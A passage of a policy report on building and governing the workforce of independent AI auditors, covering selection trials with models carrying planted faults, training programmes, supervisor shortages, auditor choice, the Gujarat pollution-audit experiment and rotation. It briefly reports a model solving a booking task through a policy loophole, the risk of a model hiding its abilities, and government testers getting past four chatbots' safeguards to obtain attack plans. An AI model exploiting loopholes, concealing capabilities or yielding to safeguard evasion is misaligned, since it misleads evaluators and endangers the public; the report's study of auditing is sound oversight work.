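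Each participant would audit eight models, using the same tools and with four hours for each model. Some models would have a hidden fault and others would be harmless, and participants wouldn't know how many of each there were. For each model, they would report whether it has a fault, how confident they are and what evidence they found. Markers who hadn't seen the participants' names or selection scores would count missed faults and false alarms separately. They would also check whether participants' confidence matched their results, because an auditor who is confidently wrong does more damage than one who admits doubt.

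The organisers would then unseal the scores and calculate each test's correlation with performance in the audits. They could also check whether two cheap tests together predict that performance as well as an expensive one.

If each participant judged only eight models, luck would be a serious problem. Suppose that participants judge 70% of models correctly on average, and that their true accuracy varies with a standard deviation of ten percentage points. A test with a true validity of 0.4 would then correlate with their scores at only about 0.21. The organisers would need around 170 people for an 80% chance of detecting that correlation, and about 650 to distinguish the test from one with a validity of 0.2. There are only about 170 outside technical auditors working today, but MATS alone had 804 applicants reach the last stage of one round.

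Paying 170 people for 32 hours of work each would cost about $816,000 at $150 an hour, the rate Anthropic paid human researchers in its August study. Building the models and marking the reports would cost extra. The total is a lot for one small evaluator but modest compared with METR's $71 million, and several employers could use the results.

The organisers would have to keep the faults secret and replace them regularly. They would also need several kinds of fault, so that the trial didn't reward familiarity with the kind one laboratory prefers. Since planted faults may not resemble real ones, employers should track how participants perform in their first real audits and have a second team repeat some of that work.

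## How fast training can produce auditors

A good selection test only sorts the people who apply, and those who can't yet do the work still need training. Irwin (2026), in *Independent AI auditors have a recruitment problem*, reports that too few people have the skills to staff IVOs for a strong regime like the one proposed in Massachusetts, which would let auditors see models early and question AI firms. Irwin adds that training more people may take longer than many realise.

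### The main routes

The Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator (ARENA), a short technical course in London, trains about 80 people a year. It taught 27 people in autumn 2025 and had 29 participants in January 2026, and 26 people finished the course it ran that summer. Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of £817,200 for the programme (*Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator*). If the grant paid for three courses of 27 people, each place cost about £10,000.

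The MATS fellowship is longer and costs more. In the summer of 2026, MATS gave each fellow a $15,000 stipend and $12,000 for computing, plus housing, meals and travel. MATS has since moved from two cohorts a year to three. If every cohort had 120 fellows, MATS would train 360 people a year, though many of them would not be learning to audit.

| Route | Length | Content | Supervision | Cost per trainee | Yearly output |
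|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short course (ARENA) | 4–5 weeks | Programming exercises and a small project | Teaching assistants | Perhaps £10,000 | About 80 |
| Fellowship (MATS) | 10–12 weeks, with an optional 6–12 more months | One research project | A mentor and a research manager | About $27,000–$30,000, plus living costs | Up to about 360 |
| Doctorate | Usually 3–6 years | A thesis | An academic | Several years of stipend and fees | No count for auditing |
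| Conversion from another profession | Weeks to months | Whatever the first profession did not teach | The new employer | Mostly salary | No count |

Ryan Kidd, co-director of MATS, has suggested that many people rejected by AI safety programmes should apply for a doctorate in computer science or work at an ordinary technology company. Doctoral students get years of research practice, and some could later supervise others. But a student who starts in 2027 would finish in 2030 at the earliest, two years after Illinois starts requiring audits.

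Conversion is quicker because the trainee already has half of the skills. A security tester knows how to break into a system, a financial auditor knows how to document evidence, and a virologist can tell whether a model's advice would work. Legal 500's *Finding AI Governance Talent* (2026) describes a search for consultants to assess a technology company's uses of AI against its internal policies. The recruiters found only a handful of people who already did exactly this. They mostly put forward lawyers from data privacy and risk management, whose data protection assessments resemble AI risk assessments. The company trained its consultants thoroughly before giving them live cases, and later searches went much faster. But the consultants were applying an existing framework, which is much easier to teach than finding a hidden fault in a frontier model.

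Professional bodies and part-time courses also serve people who can't leave their jobs. *AI Training Critical as Governance Challenges Grow* (Maundrill, 2026) reports that ISACA is adding an AI governance credential to its certificates. TARA's *Widening AI Safety's Talent Pipeline* describes a 14-week, part-time technical course for professionals and students who can't spend months at a fellowship overseas.

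### Five weeks at ARENA

The first week at ARENA is an optional refresher, in which trainees build and train simple neural networks. In the second, they build a transformer, the kind of network behind modern language models, and use interpretability tools to examine how models work inside. They spend the third week on reinforcement learning, including the methods developers use to train chatbots on human feedback.

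The fourth week covers evaluations. Trainees work out how a model might cause harm, use a language model to write test questions, and build an agent. They also learn Inspect, UK AISI's software for running tests. The final week is for individual projects and career advice. Most days start with a lecture. Trainees then program in pairs and can ask a teaching assistant for help when they get stuck.

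ARENA's trainees in the summer of 2026 rated their ability in evaluations at an average of 3.7 out of 10 before the course and 7.3 after it. These are self-ratings from a survey, so they measure confidence more than skill. The trainees also thought they could have learned the evaluation material on their own in 1.3 weeks, compared with 3.3 weeks for reinforcement learning. Only one of the 26 chose evaluations as their favourite part. Some wanted clearer guidance on what separates a strong evaluation from a weak one, including how to use baselines and statistical significance.

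That request matters for auditing, because a person who can build a test but can't tell whether it is good will confidently report worthless results. ARENA's published topics also leave out much of an audit, such as agreeing the scope, judging a company's records and writing up a disputed finding. The course is good preparation for a junior evaluation engineer, but ARENA doesn't claim that it produces auditors.

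### From project to paper at MATS

A MATS fellow spends the whole programme on research. According to MATS's *Anthropic*, mentors from Anthropic's staff pitch projects to their group of fellows, the fellows can pitch their own, and each fellow then gets a project and mentors that fit their interests. These fellows often receive funding to continue after the programme, usually until they have written a paper as first or joint first author.

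Each fellow also has a research manager, who need not be an expert in the project. MATS's *Research Manager* says the job involves talking to fellows and mentors about what a project needs, commenting on papers, and making sure there is a plan for finishing the project.

Fellows practise choosing what to try and explaining uncertain results, which set exercises can't teach well. Whether they learn to audit depends on their mentor. A fellow who spends three months testing models with METR staff will learn a lot about evaluations, while one who works on theory or policy may never run an evaluation.

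A trainee who took ARENA, MATS and a MATS extension in turn would need roughly 10 to 16 months, plus the waits between applications. That seems a reasonable guess for how long a strong programmer needs to become a useful junior member of an audit team. Learning to lead a team would take longer.

### What a newcomer has to learn

The *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, predicts that new outside evaluators' first tests will include automated evaluations, a simpler kind of test in which software grades the answers.

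Agents are harder to test because, as *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) explains, evaluators have to check the harness (the software that lets a model use tools), the transcript and the grader as well as the model. The paper gives the example of Claude Opus 4.5, which solved a customer's flight-booking problem through a loophole in the airline's policy and failed the test as written. A beginner who looked only at the score would wrongly conclude that the model couldn't solve the problem.

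Newcomers also need some ideas from psychology, where researchers have long had to measure things they can't see. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) starts with construct validity, which is whether a test measures what it is meant to measure. A test of hacking ability that covers only the kinds of attack that are easy to score leaves out part of that ability. A separate idea, inter-rater reliability, is whether two graders give the same answer the same mark.

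*Emerging Trends in AI Agent Evaluation*, the Princeton group's paper, is partly a guide for people learning this work. In their summary of it, Chen and colleagues say that evaluators must examine everything an agent did, including any shortcuts, and work out which part of the system caused a change in its performance. They also warn that laboratory results may not hold in use, citing a randomised trial by METR in which software developers took longer with AI tools than without them. The trial used the tools of early 2025, so its result is out of date, but an evaluator still needs to know how to run such a trial.

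The Princeton group advises prospective evaluators to find the roles or questions that best fit their expertise, and to work out what kinds of independence the work requires. It particularly encourages people from disciplines that have not yet taken part. An economist who has run field trials, for example, could study how agents change a workplace without first learning to build a transformer. This approach favours converting specialists from other fields over sending everyone through the same technical course, and it would also reduce shared blind spots. The advice draws on about three years of work on agent evaluation, but the group has not tested whether these specialists make better evaluators.

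### Where the alumni went

MATS says that about 80% of its alumni work directly in AI safety or security, but the surveys behind such figures leave the true share uncertain. *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* (utilistrutil, 2024) reported that 78% of respondents were doing alignment research or similar work, but only 46% of alumni from the first four programmes had replied. The true share could be anywhere from 36%, if none of the others worked in the field, to 90%, if all of them did.

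A later survey, from 2025, had 123 respondents. MATS warns that engaged and successful alumni were more likely to reply, and treats the results as an upper bound. The table in its analysis gives the share of each cohort at AI safety organisations as 83% to 100%, but the text gives it as 50% to 80% or more. MATS also followed up with 36 fellows who had stayed for an extension in 2024, and found that 61% were working full-time on AI safety within five months.

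None of these surveys reports how many alumni do evaluations or audits. ARENA names Apollo Research, METR and UK AISI among the employers of its former trainees but gives no numbers.

The figures also don't show what the programmes caused. Six of the 26 people who finished ARENA in the summer of 2026 had secured full-time jobs in AI safety, but ARENA reports that all six received their offers before the course began. Another six were in a hiring process, and two of those processes began because the trainee was at ARENA. Eight of the 26 had come to the course from AI safety jobs or fellowships.

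To measure a programme's effect, researchers need to know what similar people did without it. Suppose 80% of MATS fellows end up in AI safety but 60% would have done so anyway. A cohort of 120 would then add 24 people to the field rather than 96. The true effect could be larger or smaller, and nobody will know until a programme tracks the applicants it nearly accepted or, better, admits borderline applicants by lottery.

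Even if MATS does help its alumni's careers, it might not enlarge the field. In the 2025 survey, 32 respondents credited MATS with improving their skills, 30 with strengthening their CV, 24 with professional connections and 21 with a mentor's reference. Better skills can make alumni more useful to an employer, but a stronger CV may only help them get a job that someone else would have had.

### Whether supervisors are the scarce resource

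Training programs have plenty of applicants. ARENA received 571 applications for its summer course, and MATS turns away most of the people who apply. A rough, unpublished estimate is that AI safety fellowships of all kinds will graduate 2,000 to 2,500 people in 2026, while Kidd estimates that the whole field has 2,000 to 4,000 FTEs. The field would have to grow by at least half in a year to employ all the graduates.

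The employers MATS interviewed in late 2025 blamed a shortage of senior researchers who could supervise these people, and AI may be making that shortage worse. MATS reports that these employers found experienced engineers could spot and correct bad code from an AI agent, while junior engineers often accepted it. Within two to five years, the employers expected to need fewer juniors for technical work and more people who could judge AI output. If agents take over the simple jobs juniors used to learn from, future supervisors will also be harder to train.

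The evidence for this explanation is decent but not conclusive. The interviewees were describing their own hiring, and MATS exists to fix talent shortages. MATS also found a few large organisations that had the capacity to take on more people but were limited by internal headcount caps. METR's difficulty matching AI companies' pay is another explanation for slow growth. The shortage may be less severe for company-practice audits, because accounting firms already have experienced people who can supervise juniors.

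Some supervision doesn't need a senior researcher. A research manager can keep a project on schedule and notice when a trainee is stuck, which leaves the mentor free to make technical judgements. But managers are hard to find too. *The most overlooked roles in AI safety* (2026), by the career advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, calls operations and management roles neglected. MATS's *Recruiting Lead* says the fellowship wants to fill more than 40 full-time positions of its own within a year.

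### What 100 supervisors could produce

Suppose that 100 auditors are senior enough to teach. Each trains two people a year, and 60% of the trainees stay in auditing:

100 supervisors × 2 trainees × 0.6 = 120 new auditors a year

If nobody leaves and no trainee starts teaching, there will be 460 auditors after three years: the original 100 and 360 new ones.

Departures reduce this total directly, and they also slow training when the person leaving is a supervisor. The total after three years is about 365 if 10% of the auditors leave each year, and about 280 if 20% leave.

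Over a longer period, the total also depends on how soon the new auditors can teach. The next table gives the number of auditors after six years.

| Years before a new auditor can supervise | Nobody leaves | 10% leave each year | 20% leave each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,684 | 1,045 | 616 |
| 4 | 964 | 573 | 321 |
| 5 or more | 820 | 478 | 262 |

Technical AI safety as a whole has recently grown by about 21% a year, a rate that doubles it in about 3.6 years. At that rate, 100 auditors would become 177 after three years and 314 after six. Reaching 460 in three years would take growth of 66% a year. Only the more pessimistic assumptions in the table produce growth close to the field's recorded rate, which is probably an underestimate.

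A supervisor can realistically train two people a year. MATS places about 120 fellows with about 100 mentors in each cohort, so a mentor who took part twice a year would train 2.4 people on average. The assumption that 60% of trainees stay in auditing is more doubtful. MATS's follow-up found a similar share, 61%, but it counted alumni working on AI safety of any kind. In McAleese's headcount, about one in six technical staff worked for a specialist evaluator. If only one in six of the trainees who stayed in AI safety became auditors, 100 supervisors would add 20 auditors a year.

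The assumption of 100 supervisors is the most optimistic, since only 100 to 200 people do outside technical checks. If 25 of those people could teach, they would train 30 auditors a year, so training another 128 would take more than four years. Teaching would also leave them less time to audit. If each trainee took up one day of a supervisor's week, 25 supervisors with two trainees each would lose as much auditing time as ten full-time auditors provide.

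A government that wants faster growth should look for experienced people from other fields as well as promising graduates. If 10% of auditors leave each year, halving the wait before new auditors can teach, from four years to two, raises the six-year total from 573 to 1,045. An engineer who has led security tests for a decade might be ready to supervise other security testers within a year or two, while a recent graduate probably would not.

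### When AI companies hire the trainees

Some critics object that training programmes supply staff to AI companies as much as to the people meant to check them. MATS's *Anthropic* partly supports this objection by listing Anthropic, Redwood Research and OpenAI as places where MATS fellows often end up, since two of those are frontier developers. MATS's 2025 survey has a "frontier lab" column with shares of 50% to 100%, but the column is undefined and overlaps almost entirely with the one for AI safety organisations, so it can't settle the question.

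The best available figure is much lower, at 4.5%. Of 647 current and former participants in nine AI safety fellowships, about 30 worked at frontier developers outside the safety teams. The count is based on quick judgements from public profiles, and it excludes people on the companies' safety teams, who are also unavailable for outside auditing.

Defenders of the programmes can point to Apollo Research, which MATS alumni co-founded. One alumnus who starts an evaluation group can make up for several who join a developer. People who leave a developer also know how its internal systems work, which makes them valuable as auditors, though the cooling-off periods that *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends would delay their move into auditing.

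These are good replies to the claim that the programmes do harm, but a planner still has to subtract the people who join developers. If a third of those who stayed in the field in the worked example joined developers, the yearly gain would fall from 120 auditors to 80. A funder could require trainees to spend two years in independent evaluation, as some governments require a period of service from doctors whose training they pay for, though few trainees would sign if the pay was much worse than at developers.

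The companies also do much of the teaching. MATS's mentors include staff from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and employers in this field trust a known mentor's reference more than almost anything else. A new auditor may therefore owe their first job to someone at a company they will later have to criticise. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) warns that evaluators who work on developers' terms risk capture by the industry, and that risk can begin in training. Programmes could reduce it by paying more people at METR, AISI and universities to mentor, but the audits need those people too.

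## Who should choose the auditor

Even an auditor with no personal ties to a developer may report badly if the developer hires the auditor, pays the fee and can pick someone else next time if it dislikes the report. Other clients may also hear which auditors are easy to deal with. An auditor may be able to keep the work without lying, by accepting a narrow scope or leaving out a finding that the client would dispute. The four main ways to appoint an auditor differ in who can end the auditor's work.

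| Arrangement | Who can drop the auditor | Main attraction | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company chooses freely | The company | Fast, and the company trusts the people it lets in | The auditor has a reason to please the client |
| The company chooses from a licensed list | The company, or the state by removing the licence | Keeps out unqualified firms | The company can pick the most lenient firm on the list |
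| The state assigns an auditor | The state | The auditor gains little by pleasing the company | The state must know who is competent |
| Public employees do the audit | The state | There is no client to lose | Low pay and political pressure |

### Anthropic's choice of Accenture

Letting developers choose their own auditors is quick. Amodei promised embedded evaluators on 12 September 2026, and six days later Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) named Accenture as the first. A state agency would have needed months to draw up a list. Developers also have secrets to protect, and embedded evaluators would have about as much access as employees. A leak of a model's weights could do great harm, so developers have good reason to want evaluators they trust. They also know which parts of their systems are new and which specialists could test them.

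Some of these arguments don't require letting developers choose their auditors freely. If a developer is worried about leaks, a state could still appoint the auditor but give the developer a right to object to a particular evaluator on security grounds. A developer's knowledge of its own systems can also make an audit worse, because a developer that knows where its weaknesses are can hire an auditor whose strengths are in other areas.

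Faculty, Accenture's AI business, will lead the work, which includes attacking the models, assessing their alignment and testing their safeguards. Anthropic says it chose Accenture because the company helps businesses and governments deploy AI in many industries, which informs its approach to safety. That experience is a good reason to ask Accenture how a bank's use of Claude might go wrong, but a weaker reason to ask it whether a model in training is hiding its abilities.

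According to Cadena 3's *Evaluadores de IA embebidos*, some critics mocked the idea that a consulting firm was qualified for the job. Their mockery is poor evidence against Faculty, whose staff are not general consultants, but the critics and Anthropic have no agreed test of whether the firm is qualified. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, said that the qualifications for deciding who can evaluate what need to be much more standardised.

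Accenture has a conflict of interest because Anthropic is paying it to evaluate Anthropic's own AI safety. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Accenture also has the largest deployment of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, so it has a business relationship to protect as well as a fee. Anthropic accepts that the funding arrangement is not ideal. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*, Anthropic will pay directly because the work is urgent, but it thinks the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources. ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* reports that the deal is non-exclusive. Anthropic will add other evaluators, and Accenture will work for other developers. That would make Accenture less dependent on Anthropic,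 though still dependent on developers as a group.

Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years. If an evaluator costs $500,000 a year with overheads, half of one company's investment would employ 200 people for those five years, which equals the highest estimate of the field's current size. The largest planned increase in the number of auditors may come with a serious conflict of interest, and a planner would have to decide how many of those people to count as independent.

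### What the evaluators asked for

On the day of the Accenture announcement, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations published an open letter, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They asked for at least five things:

- **Independence:** developers should not own or govern the evaluator, have other significant business with it, or make any payment depend on its findings. The evaluator should keep full editorial control.
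- **Variety:** each developer should take in several organisations with different expertise, and let them say where they disagree.
- **Openness:** evaluators should be able to speak to the company's board without a filter and publish their findings, after a time-limited process for removing sensitive details.
- **Protection:** evaluators should be safe from retaliatory lawsuits and confident that their funding will survive an unflattering report.
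- **Access:** evaluators should get what the company's own senior risk assessors get, including private conversations with staff.

Accenture appears to fail the first condition because of its Claude Code business. The signatories include the heads of Transluce, Vals AI and AVERI, whose organisations might gain if a consulting firm could not do the work. But the condition is sensible and would apply to them too.

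However, all five conditions leave the choice of evaluator to the developer. A company could meet them all and still decline to invite back an evaluator that had embarrassed it. Guaranteed funding would protect that evaluator's salaries but not its access to the company's models.

### Why a licensed list may not help

The policy analyst Keller Scholl argues in *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety* that licensing leaves the same incentive in place. His main example is the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks bundled loans and paid an agency to rate each bundle. If the agency's analyst thought a bundle did not deserve the top rating, the bank could take it to a more compliant competitor. The agencies had government approval, as IVOs would. An agency that turned business away lost market share immediately, while any penalty for an inaccurate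 rating would come years later and would not threaten the firm's survival.

Scholl expects IVOs to do the minimum the state allows and compete on speed and price. He doubts that customers would stop them. People who buy a building usually want strict fire codes because they don't want it to burn down. But much of the harm from a dangerous AI model would fall on people other than its buyers, so some buyers might see light checks as a sign that the developer is concentrating on useful features.

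Evidence suggests that the rating agencies' main problem was not a lack of skill. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites a study by Griffin and Tang of two teams inside one agency. The team that monitored existing ratings judged complex loan bundles more accurately than the team that dealt with the business side, and the gap between their judgments predicted later downgrades. The agency employed people who could see the risks, but the ratings it sold did not fully reflect them.

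Scholl was attacking a scheme from Fathom, a nonprofit that sponsored California's verification bill, according to a State Assembly committee analysis. The scheme would give developers that opted in some protection from lawsuits. SB 813 as enacted gives them much less protection, so they have less reason to look for an easy certificate. If California made verification compulsory, they would again have a strong reason to look for one, because they would need a satisfactory report to stay in business.

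### The experiment in Gujarat

The best test of a different system comes from the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, its High Court has required plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor from a pool of state-certified firms. Audit teams needed technical qualifications and had to renew their certification every two years. No team could audit more than 15 plants a year, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. The regulator could decertify an auditor for inaccurate reports.

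Even so, plants and auditors told the researchers that a report could cost as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees (about $200 to $300). Taking and analysing all the readings at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees, so many auditors were evidently skipping some of them.

Duflo and colleagues worked with the state regulator on a trial covering 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. They randomly placed 233 of the plants under a new system, which changed four things:

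- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid every auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings (back-checks).
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

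The back-checks showed that auditors under the old system underreported pollution. Auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in boiler smoke, while the back-checks found that 59% did. Auditors placed 73% of plants just below that limit, where the back-checks found 19%. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limit.

The new system reduced false reports of compliance by about 80%. Some remained, since auditors still placed 39% of plants just below the limit for particles, while the back-checks found 14% in that range. The audit firms that worked under both systems at once (nine in the first year and 15 in the second) reported more pollution under the new one, so the improvement did not come from selecting better auditors.

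About six months after the last audits, plants under the new system also polluted less than the comparison group, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. Most of the reduction was in water pollution and among the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limits hardly changed. Part of the difference comes from a few extremely high readings in the comparison group. Capping the top 1% of readings reduces the effect to 0.11 standard deviations, which is still statistically significant.

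### What carries over to AI

The trial is strong evidence that certified auditors can report falsely when their clients choose them, and that the same auditors can report much more accurately under other rules. A licence and a limit on repeat audits were not enough to prevent false reports, which is a serious problem for the idea that letting clients choose from a licensed list would keep AI auditors honest.

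The experiment can't show whether assignment works by itself. Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package because they had too few plants to test each part separately. They also thought the parts depended on one another. An assigned auditor who earned too little to cover the tests would still skip them, and a well-paid auditor whom nobody checked could still take a bribe. Reported pollution rose sharply at the start of the second year, when bonuses for accuracy began, which suggests that the bonuses had their own effect. But every auditor in the new system became eligible for them at the same time, so this before-and-after comparison is weaker than the main one.

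Back-checks would be harder for AI. In Gujarat, a second team could measure the same chimney in the same way, usually within a couple of weeks. A second AI audit team can rerun a test on a saved copy of a model, but two careful teams may still disagree about what the result means. If the programme of 128 people repeated a fifth of its assessments in full, it would need 154. Regulators could also test auditors with planted faults. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical proposal by Rahman in which whoever hires the monitor secretly changes something and sees whether the monitor reports it. If the developer cooperated, an AI regulator could slip a model with a known fault into a real audit.

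Gujarat also had plenty of auditors, and more volunteered than the trial needed. There are few AI auditors, and they are not interchangeable. If only two organisations can assess biological risks, a developer can guess which one will be drawn.

The effect is also unlikely to be the same size in AI auditing. Many of Gujarat's auditors apparently made up numbers, and there is no evidence that METR or Apollo Research has done so. They face milder temptations, so removing those temptations may achieve less. Gujarat's regulator also punished polluters, and in the year before the trial it cut off water or electricity to about a tenth of the plants. A developer that faces no penalty for a bad report has less reason to change anything.

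### Assignment by the state

In recommendations that Newsom released on 18 November, a panel said California should consider having officials assign evaluations to auditors, instead of letting AI companies hire them, according to CalMatters. Its proposal to license auditors was firmer. The panel also suggested a surcharge on the fees that AI companies pay auditors, to fund public computing. This implies that the companies would keep paying, though the state could collect the money and set the rate.

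Saxena reports in *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days* that Newsom's administration has drafted legislation requiring outside oversight and wants lawmakers to pass it before he leaves office. If lawmakers required assigned auditors without central payment and back-checks, they would be copying only one part of the Gujarat system and could not expect the same results.

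Central payment needs an institution to run it. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes an independent body to handle accreditation and funding. Such a body could collect fees from every developer and pay auditors at a fixed rate, so that no auditor would depend on a single client's goodwill.

Scholl also objects to random assignment, which reformers proposed for the rating agencies. He thinks it would destroy the competition that is supposed to make IVOs invent better tests. An auditor with guaranteed work does have less reason to innovate, but the auditors in Gujarat still competed, for accuracy bonuses instead of clients. A state could likewise give more work to auditors whose findings held up when a second team checked them. Developers could still hire anyone they liked for extra tests, but only the assigned audit would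 count legally.

### Audits by public employees

Public employees don't risk losing a client when they audit a developer, and they can sometimes start without the developer's permission. In the spring of 2026, staff of the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, tested Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok. FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* reports that they got past the safeguards on all four without the developers' knowledge. The developers therefore couldn't have narrowed the scope of the test or prepared for it.

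According to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing*, the GAO agreed with Anthropic that the covert tests included too few trials for statistical significance and could not be used to compare the platforms. Covert testers also have access only to what the public can use, so they can't examine a model in training, read internal records or interview engineers unless the developer agrees or the law compels it.

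Public auditors would also work for politicians, who may want a favourite company cleared or an unpopular one punished. Scholl gives the example of vaccines, which have become political despite the evidence that they are safe. Fixed terms for senior auditors and a duty to publish would help. Pay is a harder problem, because a government would be competing with Anthropic and OpenAI for the same few specialists.

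### Whether a small pool can be independent

METR shows how hard it is to be independent in a small field. It takes no money from AI companies or their executives, but critics, including the former White House adviser David Sacks, have questioned its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. The funding policy prevents a developer from cutting METR's salaries, but it doesn't cover friendships, former colleagues or donors who also own shares in a developer. METR also needs developers' cooperation, and it used free credits from OpenAI to investigate OpenAI's agents.

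The people writing the rules come from the same circles. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) lists the four experts who advised the state. One of them, Gillian Hadfield, had earlier described a similar verification scheme with Jack Clark of Anthropic, according to Scholl. Another, Rob Reich, signed the evaluators' letter. These ties make agreement among these people weaker evidence than agreement among strangers, though they don't make the experts' advice wrong.

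A ban on every personal tie would leave too few auditors. If 12 people can judge biological risks and eight of them have worked with someone now at Anthropic, the ban would leave only four to audit Anthropic, too few for a team of six. It would be better to bar people who have a financial interest in the developer or recently worked there, publish weaker ties, and put someone from outside the field on each team. Barring an auditor from one developer need not raise the total number required, because that person can audit another, but it causes a shortage when most people in a specialty have ties to the same company.

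### What rotation would add

Rotation limits the time an auditor has to grow comfortable with one client, but each new team has to learn how the company works. Three former heads of the US Securities and Exchange Commission supported mandatory rotation of company auditors in 2002, though Congress did not adopt it.

The programme of 128 people covers 24 combinations of developer and risk area, with a team of six for each. If a new team needs an extra month to get oriented, each change of team adds six person-months. The table gives the total staff needed, assuming nine productive months per person.

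| Teams change | One month to learn | Two months to learn |
|---|---|---|
| Every three years | 133 | 139 |
| Every year | 144 | 160 |
| At every assessment | 160 | 192 |

The increase could be smaller, because the estimate of 128 is based on Apollo's first embedded assessment at OpenAI, which may already include some time for learning. On these figures, changing teams every three years requires few extra people, while changing them at every assessment could require 50% more people.

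Rotating auditors does little if the developer still picks the replacement. Duflo and colleagues point out that a lenient auditor can also hope for work from other plants. Similarly, an auditor who must leave OpenAI next year still has reason to look agreeable to Google. A rotation rule should therefore also require that someone other than the developer assign the auditor.

Compulsory rotation would also need enough separate organisations. Six METR researchers already have employee-level access at Anthropic, and METR has also signed an agreement with OpenAI, so if the two companies swapped evaluators, each might get METR again. In a specialty with only one capable organisation, rotation would leave a developer with no qualified auditor. A state could start with evaluation engineering, where several groups could take over from one another, and exempt scarcer specialties until each had at least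 two capable organisations.
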